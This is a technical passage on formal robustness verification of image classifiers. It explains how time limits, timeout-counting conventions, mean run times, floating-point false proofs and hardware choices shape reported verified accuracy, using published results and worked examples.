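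The actual total time is usually much lower than nT, because most images finish early. If every undecided run uses its full limit, the undecided images alone take n × U(T) × T, so the total lies between that figure and nT. Results from Melis and colleagues show how much the undecided images matter. The table gives the certification time for five of their networks, measured on a partition of an A100 GPU. The "left over" column, calculated from their accuracy figures, gives the number of images out of 10,000 that survived the attack but that the verifier did not prove robust.

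| Network | Left over | Total time | Share of worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2 | 767 s | 0.008% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 66 | 53,200 s | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 331 | 261,000 s | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 85 | 35,800 s | 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 295 | 154,000 s | 1.5% |

The total time ranges from 13 minutes to three days, although every row has the same number of images and the same limits. Most of the difference comes from the number of images left over. Dividing each total by that number gives about 380 to 810 seconds per image, a narrow range compared with that of the totals. A few hundred hard images can therefore take up much of the time spent on a test set of 10,000.

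On the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, at least some of the runs for the 331 images left over must also have ended before 1,000 seconds, presumably when branch and bound reached its 400-second limit. Running all 331 for 1,000 seconds each would have taken 331,000 seconds, more than the whole test set took.

The same limit can therefore be practical for one network but too long for another. Melis and colleagues report that, for each of their adversarially trained teacher networks, the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds. A full test would probably have come much closer to the worst case, in which every image uses the full time limit.

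### More images or more time for each

A researcher with a fixed amount of computing time can use it to test more images or to give each image a longer limit. Suppose 100 hours (360,000 seconds) are available. To be certain of finishing, the researcher has to plan for the worst case, in which every image uses its full limit of T seconds. The number of images is then n = 360,000/T, so a limit of 1,000 seconds allows 360 images and a limit of 100 seconds allows 3,600.

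The smaller sample gives a less precise estimate. If the images are a random sample and a share p of them is proved robust, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a verified accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points for 360 images and 0.8 for 3,600, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of images. If the images are sampled from a test set of 10,000 and only the result for that test set matters, the errors are slightly smaller, at 2.5 and 0.7 points.

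A longer time limit reduces the share of images that the verifier leaves undecided, but only to the extent that the extra time produces proofs or counterexamples. Testing more images only measures that share more precisely. If 10% of runs time out at 100 seconds, about 10% will time out whether the sample has 360 images or 3,600.

The two kinds of uncertainty can be combined in a rough calculation. The robust accuracy R lies between V(T) and V(T) + U(T), and sampling error widens this range by about 1.96 standard errors at each end, if we want 95% confidence. The width of the range is therefore approximately

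U(T) + 3.92 × standard error.

The second term is about 10 percentage points for 360 images and 3 for 3,600, so in this example the longer limit narrows the range only if it lowers the unresolved share by more than 7 points. The table compares two hypothetical networks.

| Network | Unresolved at 100 s | Width with 3,600 images | Unresolved at 1,000 s | Width with 360 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
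| A | 12% | 15 points | 9% | 19 points |
| B | 20% | 23 points | 5% | 15 points |

The shorter limit is better for network A, because the verifier reaches a result on only a few more images with the extra time. For network B, it reaches a result on enough additional images to make up for the smaller sample.

The conflict between a longer time limit and testing more images is serious when a large share of the runs time out. Planning for every run to reach its limit often makes the choice look harder than it is, because the verified accuracy would then be zero, not 60%. The CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 from Melis and colleagues took 26 seconds per image on average. At that rate, 100 hours would be enough for about 13,800 images, more than the test set contains, so the longer limit would not require testing fewer images.

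Small samples are less of a problem in VNN-COMP, a competition that compares verifiers on the same instances. Its traffic-sign benchmark has only three images per network, far too few to estimate a network's verified accuracy. Benchmark proposers also often remove easy images, which would bias such an estimate but makes differences between verifiers easier to see.

### Starting from a target error

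A researcher could instead choose the limit based on the largest acceptable error. With a sound verifier, the verified accuracy on a given set of images is too low by at most U(T). To keep this error below 2 percentage points, the researcher could use the shortest limit for which U(T) is below 2%.

U(T) isn't known in advance, but a trial run can provide an estimate. A researcher could run the verifier on 200 random images with a long time limit and record how long each run takes. Those times show how many images would have been undecided at any shorter limit. The estimate would be rough. If 10 of the 200 images are undecided, the undecided share is 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

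Sometimes no practical time limit will meet the target. α,β-CROWN checked six networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two met a target of 2 points, and four missed it, one by more than 12 points.

Kaulen and colleagues, Melis and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues all state their limits without deriving them from a target of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues come closest, because they checked afterwards whether a shorter limit would have been enough to identify the training methods with the best combinations of ordinary and verified accuracy. They found that 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 250 seconds on Tiny ImageNet would have identified the same best combinations as 1,000 seconds. However, a limit long enough to rank training methods can still leave a sizeable error in each network's verified accuracy.

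## How are timeouts counted?

A timeout doesn't show whether an image is robust, so researchers have to decide how to count it when they calculate a percentage. Most count it as a failure, but some report a range or leave the image out. Depending on the method, the same runs can give figures more than 20 percentage points apart.

### The interval for robust accuracy

Assume that the verifier is sound and that its counterexamples are genuine. Every image in V(T) is then robust, and no image in F(T) is, because the classifier gets it wrong either as it stands or after an allowed change. That leaves the unresolved images. If a share ρ of them is robust, then

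R = V(T) + ρ × U(T).

Nobody knows ρ, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

V(T) ≤ R ≤ V(T) + U(T).

Counting timeouts as failures means reporting the lower end, which is a valid guarantee because at least that share of the test images is robust. But it is a poor estimate of R because it can only be too low, and by as much as U(T). Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network can have high robust accuracy but low verified accuracy if verification is too slow.

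When no run times out, verified accuracy equals robust accuracy. Jia and Rinard (2020) achieved this in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. They used networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose internal signals are 0 or 1, so a solver for logical formulas could verify them quickly. None of their runs reached the 120-second limit, so the verified accuracy of their larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, 22.55%, is also its robust accuracy. The tradeoff was an ordinary accuracy of only 35.00%.

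### One set of results, four percentages

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and the classifier gets 800 of them right. The verifier proves 550 of these robust, finds counterexamples for 150 and times out on the remaining 100. So V(T) is 55%, U(T) is 10%, and F(T) is 35%, which includes the 200 misclassified images.

| Treatment of timeouts | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 550/1,000 | 55.0% | Share of all images proved robust, the lower bound on R |
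| Count as robust | 650/1,000 | 65.0% | Share of all images not shown to fail, the upper bound on R |
| Drop | 550/900 | 61.1% | Share proved robust among images with a known result |
| Drop, along with misclassified images | 550/700 | 78.6% | Share proved robust among correctly classified images with a known result |

Unlike the others, the last figure measures how often a correct answer is also robust. The runs establish only that this rate is between 550/800 and 650/800, or 68.8% and 81.3%. A reader who compared 78.6% from one paper with 55.0% from another would see a gap of almost 24 points, even if both papers had tested the same network with the same verifier.

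Dropping the timeouts gives the right value of R only if the unresolved images are robust at the same rate as all the others. In the example, 61.1% of the 100 unresolved images would have to be robust. But the verifier runs only on correctly classified images, and 78.6% of those with a known result were robust. Even if the timeouts were a random selection of the runs, we would expect about 79 of them to be robust and R to be 62.9%, slightly higher than the 61.1% we get by dropping them.

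The images that time out are the hard ones, so they are not a random sample. An attack quickly settles many of the non-robust images, which suggests that the remaining images are robust more often than average. But hard images often have small margins, some of which may be slightly below zero. The true ρ could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among the settled images.

Dropping timeouts can also give a weaker verifier a higher score. If a weaker verifier missed 50 of the 150 counterexamples and timed out on those images instead, the third figure would rise from 61.1% to 64.7% and the fourth from 78.6% to 84.6%. Counting timeouts as robust has the same problem, and the second figure would rise to 70.0%. The first figure, V(T), would stay at 55.0%. V(T) is a good headline figure because, with a sound verifier, it can rise only if the verifier proves more images robust.

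### Timeouts in published results

Xiao and colleagues reported both bounds of the interval. They trained networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs, so that verification would be faster, and gave the verifier 120 seconds per image. The table shows five of their networks. The "pruned" networks were trained adversarially, and unimportant weights and ReLUs were removed in several steps. The "stable" networks were also trained with the new method. The timeout column is the difference between the two bounds.

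| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound | Timeouts | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, adversarial training only | 19.00% | 96.00% | 77.00% | 2,970 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, pruned | 91.58% | 94.45% | 2.87% | 6.4 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, stable | 94.33% | 94.38% | 0.05% | 0.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, pruned | 7.09% | 33.46% | 26.37% | 82.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, stable | 20.27% | 22.74% | 2.47% | 22.3 s |

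Verifying the network in the first row was so slow that Xiao and colleagues used only the first 100 test images. They also raised the time limit to 3,600 seconds per image, but the verifier still proved only 19 images robust. A similar network with sparser weights reached 89.13% verified accuracy with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Both networks classified about 95% of test images correctly under a strong attack, so the 70-point gap in verified accuracy may have little to do with their robustness.

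Among the four networks tested with the 120-second limit, the convention for counting timeouts matters most for the pruned CIFAR-10 network. For this network, the four calculations in the worked example would give 7.1%, 33.5%, 9.6% and 29.2%. The pruned network's interval also contains the stable network's interval, so the lower bounds alone can't show which network is more robust.

An attack can lower the upper bound, because R can't exceed the share of images that the classifier still gets right under attack. For the pruned CIFAR-10 network this share was 31.28%, about two percentage points below the verifier's upper bound. The attack must therefore have found counterexamples for at least 218 of the 2,637 images on which the verifier timed out.

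Counting every timeout that survives an attack as robust would still be a mistake. On a pruned MNIST network at ε = 0.3, 91.64% of images survived the attack, but the verifier's upper bound on robust accuracy was 83.83%. So the verifier found counterexamples for at least 781 of the 10,000 images after the attack had failed on them.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* excludes timeouts from its robustness results. It compares two ways of finding a small part of a network that behaves like the whole. One tests the part on sample inputs, and the other requires a proof over a region around those inputs. A verifier then checks the parts that the sampling method found. The paper reports robustness only for cases where this check reached an answer, citing "fairness". Both methods are therefore compared on the same cases, and an unfinished check counts neither for nor against the sampling method.

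How timeouts are counted has little effect on the main results, because the highest timeout rate was 5%, on TaxiNet. The sampling method's reported robustness there was 9.5%, which corresponds to 9 of the 95 cases with an answer. Including the five timeouts would give a range of 9% to 14%, and the range on CIFAR-10 would be 46% to 47%. The method that requires proofs scored 100% on both, so it would score higher however the timeouts were counted. When the researchers varied how closely the part had to match the whole network, the TaxiNet timeout rate averaged 8.6%, so the range would be wider.

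VNN-COMP scores differ from verified accuracy because a verifier earns 10 points for either a proof or a counterexample, and nothing for a timeout. In the worked example, the 550 proofs and 150 counterexamples would earn 7,000 of a possible 8,000 points. A verifier could get full marks on a network with no robust images by finding a counterexample for every image.

The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer discourages guessing. If a verifier reported "robust" for an undecided instance and was right with probability p, its expected score would be

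10p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 15/16, or 93.75%. In the worked example, guessing "robust" for all 100 timeouts would pay off only if at least 94 of those images were robust, assuming that the organizers caught every wrong guess.

Instances on which every verifier times out don't affect the ranking. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organizers score each verifier's points as a percentage of the highest total on that benchmark, so the best verifier always receives 100. A benchmark on which the winner solved 20% of the instances therefore counts as much as one on which the winner solved them all, and the final score doesn't show how many instances remain undecided.

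### Why mean run times mislead

A time limit T also distorts the average run time, because an unfinished run would have taken longer than T, but how much longer is unknown. If researchers count each unfinished run as T, as Xiao and colleagues did, the mean is too low. If they average only the finished runs, it is usually lower still.

Suppose the limit in the worked example was 100 seconds, and that of the 700 settled images, 600 took 1 second each and 100 took 50 seconds each. The mean over settled images is 8 seconds. Counting each of the 100 timeouts as 100 seconds raises the mean to 19.5 seconds. The recorded times would be the same whether the unfinished runs needed 200 seconds each, for a true mean of 32 seconds, or 10,000 seconds each, for a true mean of 1,257 seconds.

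The mean also depends on the limit. If the unfinished runs needed 10,000 seconds each, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds would increase the recorded mean from 19.5 to 132 seconds, although the verifier would settle the same images. This makes the first row of the table from Xiao and colleagues hard to compare with the rest. The 77 timeouts account for at least 2,772 seconds of that network's 2,970-second mean. The next network in their series had a mean of 22 seconds, 135 times lower, but its limit was 120 seconds. Under that limit, the first network's mean would have been at most 120 seconds, and the ratio at most 5.5.

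When two networks are tested with the same time limit, the recorded speedup is often too small, because the limit cuts off more runs on the slower network. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the new training method reduced the recorded mean solving time by a factor of 13. The limit cut off 287 runs on the pruned network and only 5 on the stable one, so the true factor is probably larger.

These means also exclude the time needed to set up each problem, which includes computing bounds for every ReLU. For a larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, solving took 20 seconds on average and set-up took 402 seconds, so the total time for an image can far exceed the 120-second limit.

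Failing quickly can make a verifier look faster. Troxell and colleagues also counted timeouts at the limit, which was 600 seconds for most of their tasks. On the 14 tasks with paired ReLUs, the verifier NeuralSAT solved six and Marabou solved two, but their mean times over all 14 were 510 and 508 seconds. Marabou's mean was slightly lower because at least one of its twelve failures ended early, with an error or a wrong answer. If all twelve had run for 600 seconds, they alone would have brought its mean to 514 seconds.

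In a small sample, one or two timeouts can make up much of the mean time. Jia and Rinard timed one of their binarized CIFAR-10 networks on 40 images with a one-hour limit, and recorded a mean of 206 seconds and a maximum of 3,600. Each run that reaches the limit adds 90 seconds to the mean, so one or two runs must have reached it, and they account for 90 or 180 of the 206 seconds.

The median avoids much of this problem. As long as more than half of the runs finish, it is the same as it would be without a limit. In the worked example, the median over the 800 runs is 1 second whether the unfinished runs needed another minute or another year. If more than half of the runs time out, as on the first network from Xiao and colleagues, we know only that the median is above the limit. The median also does not show how slow the slow runs are, though they usually take up most of the computing time.

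A curve of the share of images settled by each time t shows both the typical run and the slow ones. In the example, it rises to 75% at 1 second and 87.5% at 50 seconds, then stays flat until the limit at 100 seconds. The median is the time at which the curve reaches 50%. The mean with timeouts entered at the limit is the area between the curve and the 100% line:

1 × 100% + 49 × 25% + 50 × 12.5% = 19.5 seconds.

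The curve shows how much of that area comes from runs that never finished. It also gives the result for every shorter time limit, and if it is still rising at T, more time would probably settle more images. Separate curves for proofs and counterexamples are even more useful, because only proofs add to verified accuracy.

### When the lower bound fails

All of this assumes that the proofs are correct. If a share W of the test images has false proofs, the guarantee falls to

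R ≥ V(T) − W.

If five of the 550 proofs in the worked example were false, the guaranteed share would fall from 55.0% to 54.5%. Counting timeouts as failures does not correct this error, because V(T) already includes the false proofs.

Rounding is one source of false proofs. Most verifiers reason about a network as if it used exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, this function always rises as x rises, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. The order of operations also affects the rounding, so two programs that run the same network can produce slightly different scores.

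Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can invalidate a proof. They tested MIPVerify, the complete verifier behind the results from Xiao and colleagues, on robustly trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They adjusted the brightness of ordinary images until MIPVerify could only just verify them as robust, then searched for allowed changes that would make the network misclassify them. For some of these images, they found such changes when running the network in the standard software library PyTorch, using several of its methods of calculation on both ordinary processors and GPUs.

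Jia and Rinard chose these images to have margins very close to zero. Few ordinary test images are likely to have margins this close to zero, so rounding probably has little effect on most verified accuracies. Rounding matters more when someone is deliberately looking for a failure, or when a system's safety depends on every proof.

A programming error can do more damage, because it can produce false proofs even when the margin is far below zero. Troxell and colleagues found one by building tasks with a radius slightly larger than the exact radius at which the network's answer changes. A popular verifier reported some of these non-robust tasks as robust because it mishandled "or" conditions. These conditions are common in robustness tasks, since a counterexample may lead to any of several wrong classes. The developers have since corrected the error.

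False counterexamples affect the other end of the interval. If the verifier reports one for a robust image, the image is counted in F(T), and R can exceed V(T) + U(T). These errors are easier to prevent because anyone can run the network on the reported counterexample, but rounding complicates the check close to the boundary.

VNN-COMP changed its rules on counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that violated the task's conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this slightly enlarged the set of allowed inputs, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both be accepted. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the input conditions exactly. If the network's output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but the organizers don't use it to penalize a verifier that reported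 a proof.

The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they treat a proof as wrong only if another verifier supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof on a task where every other verifier times out therefore earns 10 points instead of losing 150.

One way to remove the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic is to verify the program that runs the network. Existing tools are far from reliable at this. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to complete networks, and on average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

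## How much does verified accuracy rise with a longer limit?

Giving a verifier more time on the same images can raise verified accuracy but can't lower it. The rise is at most the share of images left unresolved at the shorter limit, and it is often far smaller, because only images that the verifier proves robust between the shorter and longer limits add to it.

### The most that extra time can add

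Suppose a verifier runs on n images without any limit, and the result for image i arrives after tᵢ seconds. Applying a limit T to this run means ignoring every result that arrives later than T, so

V(T) = (number of images with a proof and tᵢ ≤ T)/n.

A proof that arrives within T₁ seconds also arrives within any longer limit T₂, so V(T) never falls as T grows. The gain is the share of images whose proofs arrive between the two limits. All of these images were unresolved at T₁, which gives

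0 ≤ V(T₂) − V(T₁) ≤ U(T₁).

Extra time can also produce counterexamples, which reduce the unresolved share without adding to the verified accuracy. Since V, F and U always add up to 1, the exact gain is

V(T₂) − V(T₁) = [U(T₁) − U(T₂)] − [F(T₂) − F(T₁)].

In the earlier example of 1,000 images with 550 proofs and 100 timeouts, a longer limit can raise the verified accuracy to at most 65%. If it yields 30 more proofs and 20 more counterexamples, the verified accuracy rises from 55% to 58% and the unresolved share falls from 10% to 5%.

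A strong attack can lower both this maximum and the upper bound on robust accuracy. If a share A of the images survives the attack, the gain is at most A − V(T₁).

Errors also reduce how much a longer time limit can raise verified accuracy, because extra time doesn't help a run that crashed. In König's MNIST experiments, only two of α,β-CROWN's 253 unsettled runs had reached the time limit, so more time could have settled at most two more images.

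The argument depends on the verifier doing the same work in the same order whatever the limit. If a verifier divides its time between stages according to the limit, an image it verifies under a short limit may time out under a longer one. Suppose it starts branch and bound immediately when it has 100 seconds, but spends the first 240 seconds tightening its bounds when it has 300. An image that needs 80 seconds of search is verified under the 100-second limit. Under the 300-second limit, only 60 seconds remain for the search, so the image times out unless the tighter bounds shorten the search enough.

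Raising the overall limit may also not help if one stage has its own fixed limit. Melis and colleagues capped branch and bound at 400 seconds, so raising their overall limit from 1,000 to 10,000 seconds would change nothing for an image whose search already gets the full 400 seconds.

Two runs can differ slightly even with identical settings, since an image that takes 99 seconds in one run may take 101 in the next. Verified accuracy can therefore fall slightly after a rerun with a longer limit, although it can't fall within a single run.

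### From 100 to 1,000 seconds

The most detailed evidence comes from the comparison of certified training methods by Kaulen and colleagues. They trained seven-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 8/255, and for Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, with four methods:

- IBP trains on the crude interval bound that Gowal and colleagues introduced.
- CROWN-IBP also uses a tighter bound, mostly early in training.
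- SABR computes the interval bound only over a small box around an image that an attack found.
- MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the interval bound and the error under attack.

For each method and radius, they tried 300 training configurations and estimated the verified accuracies with fast incomplete verifiers. They then kept the networks on the Pareto front, meaning that no other network was at least as good on both ordinary and verified accuracy and better on one. Removing near-duplicates left 2 to 13 networks for each method and radius. They ran α,β-CROWN on these networks for all 10,000 test images, using its standard settings, an H100 GPU and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

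They then tried shorter limits and concluded that 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 250 seconds on Tiny ImageNet were enough to preserve the fronts. They put the CIFAR-10 result more cautiously in the appendix, writing that 100 seconds recovered "most configurations" on the fronts.

Verified accuracies can rise with a longer limit while the front stays the same. Suppose network A has an ordinary accuracy of 82%, and its verified accuracy rises from 60% to 63% with the longer limit. Network B has an ordinary accuracy of 80% and its verified accuracy rises from 62% to 64.5%, while network C has 79% and rises from 61% to 64%. At either limit, B is higher than C on both measures, while A has a higher ordinary accuracy than B but a lower verified accuracy. The front therefore consists of A and B both times, although all three verified accuracies rose by 2.5 to 3 points.

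Kaulen and colleagues report that the fronts moved towards higher verified accuracy as the limit grew. They plot the fronts at each limit but don't give the changes in verified accuracy as numbers. They recommend long limits for the final results in a paper.

The total running times put bounds on the missing numbers. Let N be the number of runs still going at T₁, and C(T) the total running time with limit T. Each of the N runs has used T₁ seconds by then, and can use at most T₂ − T₁ more under the longer limit. Therefore

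[C(T₂) − C(T₁)]/(T₂ − T₁) ≤ N ≤ C(T₁)/T₁.

The 100,000 runs on the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took a total of 1,311 hours with the 1,000-second limit and 208 hours with the 100-second limit. So between 4,415 and 7,477 runs were still going after 100 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for all four groups of networks whose running times the appendix compares.

| Networks | Shorter limit | Hours at 1,000 s | Hours at shorter limit | Time saved | Still running at shorter limit |
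|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, MTL-IBP | 100 s | 1,311 | 208 | factor of 6.3 | 4.4–7.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 100 s | 1,585 | 227 | factor of 7.0 | 4.9–7.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP | 250 s | 208 | 119 | factor of 1.7 | 2.1–8.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, SABR | 250 s | 888 | 445 | factor of 2.0 | 3.0–9.2% |

Verified accuracy can have risen, on average, by no more than the upper end of each range. For the CIFAR-10 networks, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds therefore added at most about 7.5 percentage points. The true gain was probably well below that, because some of these runs also timed out at 1,000 seconds and others may have ended with a counterexample.

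The calculation assumes that the figures for the shorter limits come from the same runs, cut off earlier. This seems likely because the total for the MTL-IBP networks at 1,000 seconds is slightly lower in this comparison (1,311.36 hours) than in the paper's general table of running times (1,314.97 hours), as it would be if the researchers had capped every recorded time at exactly 1,000 seconds.

Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving on CIFAR-10 as more than an order of magnitude, but their two examples are factors of 6.3 and 7.0. Making the limit ten times shorter can't reduce the total time for the same runs by more than a factor of ten, because runs that finish within the shorter limit of 100 seconds take equally long under both limits, and the rest take at most ten times as long under the longer one.

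The extra time produced few results relative to its length. On the MTL-IBP networks, the additional 1,104 hours settled at most 7,477 more images, an average of at least 531 seconds (about nine minutes) per additional image. With the 100-second limit, the average over all images was 7.5 seconds.

### Beyond 1,000 seconds

The average running times also limit how much verified accuracy an even longer limit could add. Every run that times out takes 1,000 seconds, so if the average is 50 seconds per image, at most 5% of runs timed out. The table lists this upper bound for the averages that Kaulen and colleagues report. Each percentage is an average over a group of networks, so a single network may have a larger share of timeouts.

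| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 47 s, at most 4.7% | 12 s, at most 1.2% | 37 s, at most 3.7% |
| SABR | 52 s, at most 5.2% | 16 s, at most 1.6% | 46 s, at most 4.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 27 s, at most 2.7% | 9 s, at most 0.9% | 15 s, at most 1.5% |
| IBP | 7 s, at most 0.7% | 14 s, at most 1.4% | 16 s, at most 1.6% |

Even with unlimited time, average verified accuracy could rise by at most 5.2 points for the SABR networks at 2/255 and by at most 0.7 points for the IBP networks. Some of the unresolved images are probably not robust, which would make the real maximum lower.

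### Measurements at two limits

Published counts of solved instances directly measure the effect of a longer limit. The table repeats the earlier counts from the paper by Kaulen, König and Hoos on stopping runs early, which cover α,β-CROWN after 10 and 600 seconds. These counts include both proofs and counterexamples, so the increase in proofs alone may be smaller than the increase shown.

| Benchmark | Limit | Solved | Unresolved share |
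|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional network | 10 s | 917 of 929 | 1.3% |
| MNIST, large convolutional network | 600 s | 918 of 929 | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Marabou | 10 s | 178 to 182 of 500 | about 64% |
| CIFAR-10, Marabou | 600 s | 193 of 500 | 61.4% |

The third row shows ranges because the paper gives the number of late solutions only as a range covering three verifiers. On the Marabou benchmark, 60 times as much time reduced the unresolved share by no more than 3 percentage points, although about 64% of the instances were unresolved at the start. U(T₁) is an upper bound on the gain, but it can be much larger than the actual gain.

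The number of solved instances can also stay flat at first and rise later as the time limit grows. Zhou and colleagues tried the commercial solver CPLEX on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters. After 200 seconds, it had not finished the linear program that comes before branch and bound, so raising its limit from 20 to 200 seconds would have added no proofs from the search. These runs do not show how many proofs it would have found in an hour.

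Their own method, which adds constraints during the search, has a milder form of this problem. Exploring several search trees at the start took about 2 to 10 seconds, and strengthening the constraints took another 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard instances. They note that if the limit is too short, the added constraints may not have time to help. A test with a 10-second limit could therefore underestimate how much the method gains from a 200-second limit.

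### Which networks gain the most

Two published results for MTL-IBP show how much the gain can vary. The researchers who introduced the method evaluated their CIFAR-10 networks with fast incomplete verifiers and again with a complete verifier, and Kaulen and colleagues list both sets of figures. Verified accuracy rose from 51.35% to 63.24% at ε = 2/255, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at 8/255, a gain of 0.8 points. These figures show how much there was to gain from a long search, though they are not strictly a comparison of two limits, because the verifier changed as well.

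To check their software, Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for all four methods. They measured how many images survived an attack and how many an incomplete verifier, CROWN, could prove robust. Even with unlimited time, branch and bound could add at most the difference between these two numbers.

| Training method | Room for gain at 2/255 | Room for gain at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
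| MTL-IBP | 18.7 points | 5.7 points |
| SABR | 17.8 points | 4.3 points |
| IBP | 4.3 points | 3.3 points |
| CROWN-IBP | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |

At the small radius, the two methods that include attacks in training have by far the most room for verified accuracy to rise. IBP and CROWN-IBP train with bounds that are quick to compute, so the incomplete verifier already proves robustness for most of the images on which the attack fails, and a long search can add few more.

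The effects of the radius and the training method are hard to separate in these results because the best settings change with the radius. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the interval bound and the error under attack. Kaulen and colleagues list three of the best configurations for each CIFAR-10 radius, and the weight on the bound is 0.001 or 0.002 at 2/255 but between 0.216 and 0.5 at 8/255. The width of SABR's box also increases, from 1–3% of the full width at 2/255 to 30–50% at 8/255.

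At the small radius, the best networks come from training that relies mostly on attacks. The weights overstate this reliance somewhat, because the bound on the error is always at least as large as the error under attack and so has more influence than its weight suggests. The reliance on attacks still helps to explain why verifying these networks needs more searching.

Plain IBP, which doesn't use attacks, gives some evidence that a small radius alone isn't enough to produce a large gain. Its networks took an average of 7 seconds per image at 2/255 and 14 seconds at 8/255, whereas networks from the other three methods took longer at the smaller radius. A larger radius does limit the gain, however, because fewer images survive an attack, which leaves fewer to prove.

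Melis and colleagues compared three ways of training a network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, using the same teacher and verifier settings for each. AD-CERT imitates the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images, and RSLAD-CERT does so on unperturbed images as well. CC-DIST instead imitates the teacher's internal features. The table shows the share of images for which the attack found no adversarial example and the full verification run found no proof of robustness.

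| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 3.2 points | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| RSLAD-CERT | 3.9 points | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| CC-DIST | 10.2 points | 1.1 points | 9.1 points |

At the two smaller radii, a longer search could raise verified accuracy by up to about 10 points for CC-DIST but by less than 4 for the other methods. At 8/255, it could add no more than 1.3 points for any method. For AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues set the weight on the interval bound to 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, the same pattern as in the MTL-IBP settings.

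A small weight doesn't always leave much room for a longer limit to raise verified accuracy, though. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the weight was only 0.0075, yet just 2 of the 10,000 images survived the attack but weren't verified. Nearly all of the images in that test were easy to verify.

On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues also varied the weight from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As it fell, the share of images surviving the attack rose. Verified accuracy also rose at first but then dropped sharply, so the gap between the two widened at the lowest weights, where training depended almost entirely on attacks.

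A wide gap makes a large gain possible but doesn't guarantee one. Adversarial training without any certified training leaves the widest gap, but a longer limit may still add nothing. On the adversarially trained teacher network for 2/255, the verifier tried ten images and proved none of them robust, so raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds added nothing for them. Raising it to 10,000 seconds might not help either, because the search tree grows so quickly.

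Older results show that some adversarially trained networks are much easier to verify. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained, with a limit of 200 seconds. On five of them, the verified accuracy of their new method came within 1.5 points of the upper bound from attacks, so a longer limit could have added at most 1.5 points. The largest gap was 10.5 points, on the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, which had a verified accuracy of 54.5% and an upper bound of 65.0%.

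Results on CNN-B-Adv also show that some of the unresolved images in such a gap are provable. β-CROWN, an earlier version of the verifier's search, verified only 47.5% of images with the same limit, which left a gap of 17.5 points. The new method verified 7 points more, so at least 7 of those 17.5 points were robust images. β-CROWN is complete, so it would eventually have proved them too, but its result at 200 seconds doesn't show how long that would have taken.

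## Does the same limit mean the same for every verifier and machine?

No, a limit of 600 seconds fixes the amount of work only for a given combination of verifier, settings and machine. If any of these changes, the verified accuracy of the same network can change by several percentage points, and the share of undecided images can change by much more.

### What a second buys

Suppose a verifier takes s seconds to start up and compute its first bounds, and then handles r sub-problems per second. Within a limit of T seconds, it gets through about

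N = r × (T − s)

sub-problems, and it proves an image robust if the proof needs no more than that. With r = 1,000 and s = 10, a limit of 100 seconds is enough for 90,000 sub-problems. On a machine that runs the search four times as fast but starts up no faster, the verifier would reach the same point after 32.5 seconds. A different verifier may also need a different number of sub-problems for the same proof, so a conversion that works for one verifier can be wrong for another.

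Most limits count wall-clock time, the time that passes between the start and end of a run. Processor time is the total time used by all CPU cores. In their paper on stopping runs early, Kaulen and colleagues set a wall-clock limit of 600 seconds and gave each run 28 CPU cores and a GPU. A verifier that keeps all 28 cores busy can use 16,800 seconds of processor time before it reaches that limit. If the limit were 600 seconds of processor time, the same verifier would have to stop after about 21 seconds of wall-clock time. A wall-clock limit therefore favours verifiers that divide their work among many cores, while a limit on processor time does not count work done on the GPU.

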